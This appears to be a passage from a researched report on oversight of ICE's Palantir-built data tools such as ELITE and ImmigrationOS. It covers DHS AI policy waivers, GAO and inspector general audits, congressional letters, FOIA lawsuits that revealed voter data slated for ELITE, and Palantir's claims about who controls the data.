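Classifying ELITE as high-impact would have required ICE to test it, which might have produced an error rate, something nobody outside the agency has seen. But it would not have guaranteed many other safeguards. DHS classifies Mobile Fortify as high-impact, and officers had been using it since May 2025. In January 2026, ICE still had no finished impact assessment, monitoring plan, fail-safe or appeal process for it, according to FedScoop.

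Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that it is unclear whether anyone could challenge the ELITE decision in court. DHS has since updated its AI directive, which now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including bans on particular uses, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. OMB sets stricter conditions for waiving its own safeguards, requiring a written risk assessment, yearly renewal, a report to OMB within 30 days and a public summary. The directive cannot release DHS from those conditions, but only the White House can insist on them.

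### Audits and the department's own watchdogs

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed DHS's AI inventory in February 2026 and found that it contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had not met even the minimal transparency standards the administration had set.

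GAO and the critics can both be right, because GAO reviewed the required fields and the critics asked whether the answers let the public judge the risks. ELITE's entry has something in every field but omits that the tool draws a map and scores addresses.

No public audit of ELITE or ImmigrationOS appears to exist. The DHS inspector general's August 2026 report concerned a different system, ICE's failed analytics platform RAVEn. In a more relevant report from September 2023, the inspector general found that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had used purchased phone-location data without approved privacy impact assessments. ICE rejected the recommendation to stop using the data until it had an approved assessment, but an inspector general can expose a missing assessment without having to prove injury to anyone.

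DHS has also weakened its internal checks. In March 2025 it moved to eliminate its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigated complaints about the department's treatment of people, and two ombudsman's offices that handled problems with detention and immigration benefits. DHS said the offices obstructed immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, the department said it would keep the functions that the law requires. The privacy office is separate, so these cuts alone do not explain its lower output.

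### Letters and bills in Congress

Members of Congress have mostly written letters, which agencies can ignore unless a committee follows up with a subpoena. Senators wrote to DHS in August and House members wrote to HHS in September, both demanding an end to the Medicaid transfers. Apparently, no public reply to either letter has been reported.

ICE denies keeping a database of protesters, but a letter to Congress gave more detail about what the agency collects, Joffe-Block (2026) reported for NPR in *ICE denies having a protester database*. Federal officials have acknowledged gathering information on some protesters while denying that they maintain a database that tracks US citizens. Both statements can be true if officers file the information in a general case system such as ICM, which already holds records on citizens.

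Congress has not changed the law on any of these tools. The bill to require a warrant for purchased data did not pass the Senate, though Feng and Stanley point out that it could return. In 2019 EPIC asked the House committee that funds ICE to limit the agency's funding until it improved its privacy practices. ICE has since ordered far more work from Palantir.

### What lawsuits have forced out

Anyone can sue under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) if an agency fails to release records on time, without having to show the kind of harm that EPIC failed to show in its suits over missing assessments. FOIA suits have produced more information than audits or letters have, but slowly.

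EPIC asked ICE for its Palantir records in August 2017, sued that December and settled in January 2020, after ICE had released documents in ten batches. The documents showed that FALCON, ICE's earlier Palantir tool, held Social Security numbers, financial records and call records, and could link phone numbers, GPS data and social network data. If a request for ELITE records took as long to resolve, about two and a half years, the public would get documents describing a tool that ICE had since changed several times.

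Just Futures Law, an immigrant-rights group, sued in 2019. The documents it obtained showed that HSI agents used Palantir's technology between 2014 and 2022 to map mobile phone data and analyse student visa and flight records, according to *Immigrant Advocates Are Targeting Tech* (Jensen, 2025). The group filed new requests in August 2025 and sued again in June 2026, seeking unredacted messages between ICE and Palantir and ICE's communications with the Department of Government Efficiency. Wired reported that the department, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was building a master database to track immigrants. No release from this suit appears to have been reported.

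American Oversight sued five agencies on April 21, 2026, and none of them had produced any of the records it requested by then. The requests cover contracts, policies on sharing personal data with Palantir, and messages between the company and senior officials. Nothing from the case appears to have become public yet.

The most important recent disclosure is a July 2026 HSI report that Democracy Forward obtained after suing ICE for records about the agency's role in elections. HSI wrote that voter data from Missouri, Michigan, New Mexico, Connecticut, Georgia and Kentucky was "pending Palantir entry into ELITE", according to *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026). HSI's Innovation Lab, where Palantir built ELITE's prototype, had first "enriched" the data, apparently by adding other information to it.

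ICE had received 50.6 million voter records from the Justice Department, and a senior DHS official had received another 48.4 million from what the documents call independent sources. Knutson notes that much of this may be public, since many states let people see their voter lists.

Voters are overwhelmingly citizens, so the report is the clearest documentary evidence so far that ICE planned to put citizens' records into ELITE. It does not show that the transfer took place or that any voter appeared on ELITE's map. ICE may have wanted to compare the lists with its files on noncitizens, since illegal voting is a crime and HSI investigates crimes. That would still be a new use of ELITE with a new source of data, and would call for the kind of assessment that DHS has not published.

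### Who controls the data, according to Palantir

Palantir describes itself as a "data processor", a company that supplies tools for customers to use on their own data. In an older, undated statement, Palantir said it does not provide surveillance or collection tools, sell data, or do independent analysis for its customers. On the internal page about its expanded work, which 404 Media reproduced, the company told staff that its tools enable "fair treatment and legal protections" for people of every immigration status.

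In its March letter to EFF, Palantir pointed to its engineering as evidence of good faith, saying it had built protections to match European data law well before the law was final. Such controls can limit who sees a record and log every use, but they work as the customer configures them, and ICE decides which officers get an account.

Palantir told Wired that it built and hosts ELITE but does not control or retain the data. Knutson argues that the HSI report suggests otherwise, because HSI was waiting for Palantir to enter the voter records. The report shows that ICE relied on Palantir to load records, but a data processor can do that on a customer's instructions without controlling the data, so the report does not prove Palantir's denial false. It does show that Palantir's staff do more than supply software, as the Medicaid file that ICE sent them had already suggested.

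Control is also at issue in the Maine lawsuit, in which people who observe ICE operations allege that agents compiled dossiers on them. McKay (2026), summarizing Wired in *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database*, says the agents stored the files in ICM, while Knutson reads the court filings as placing them in ELITE. Palantir has denied involvement in any database of protesters. EFF calls this a narrow denial about a single database that does not address what the company does when its customer says it has such a capability.

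Feng and Stanley accept that the administration bears ultimate responsibility and ask when a supplier shares it. They would not blame Microsoft if border officers misused an Excel spreadsheet. They consider a company more culpable if it creates demand for a product, builds it specially for the customer, offers something few others could, or tailors it to the administration's goals and tactics.

Palantir clearly meets two of these tests. It built ELITE for deportation officers, and ICE justified skipping competition by calling the company the only one able to meet its needs. The evidence on demand is mixed. On an internal page, Palantir attributes the three-week sprint to the urgency of ICE's needs, but the company then expanded its contract based on the prototype it had built during that sprint. Palantir would dispute that it meets the last test, because it says ELITE finds people whom the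 law already allows ICE to deport, which any administration might want to do. The "Special Operations" setting, which lets officers turn off the normal filters, makes that answer less convincing.
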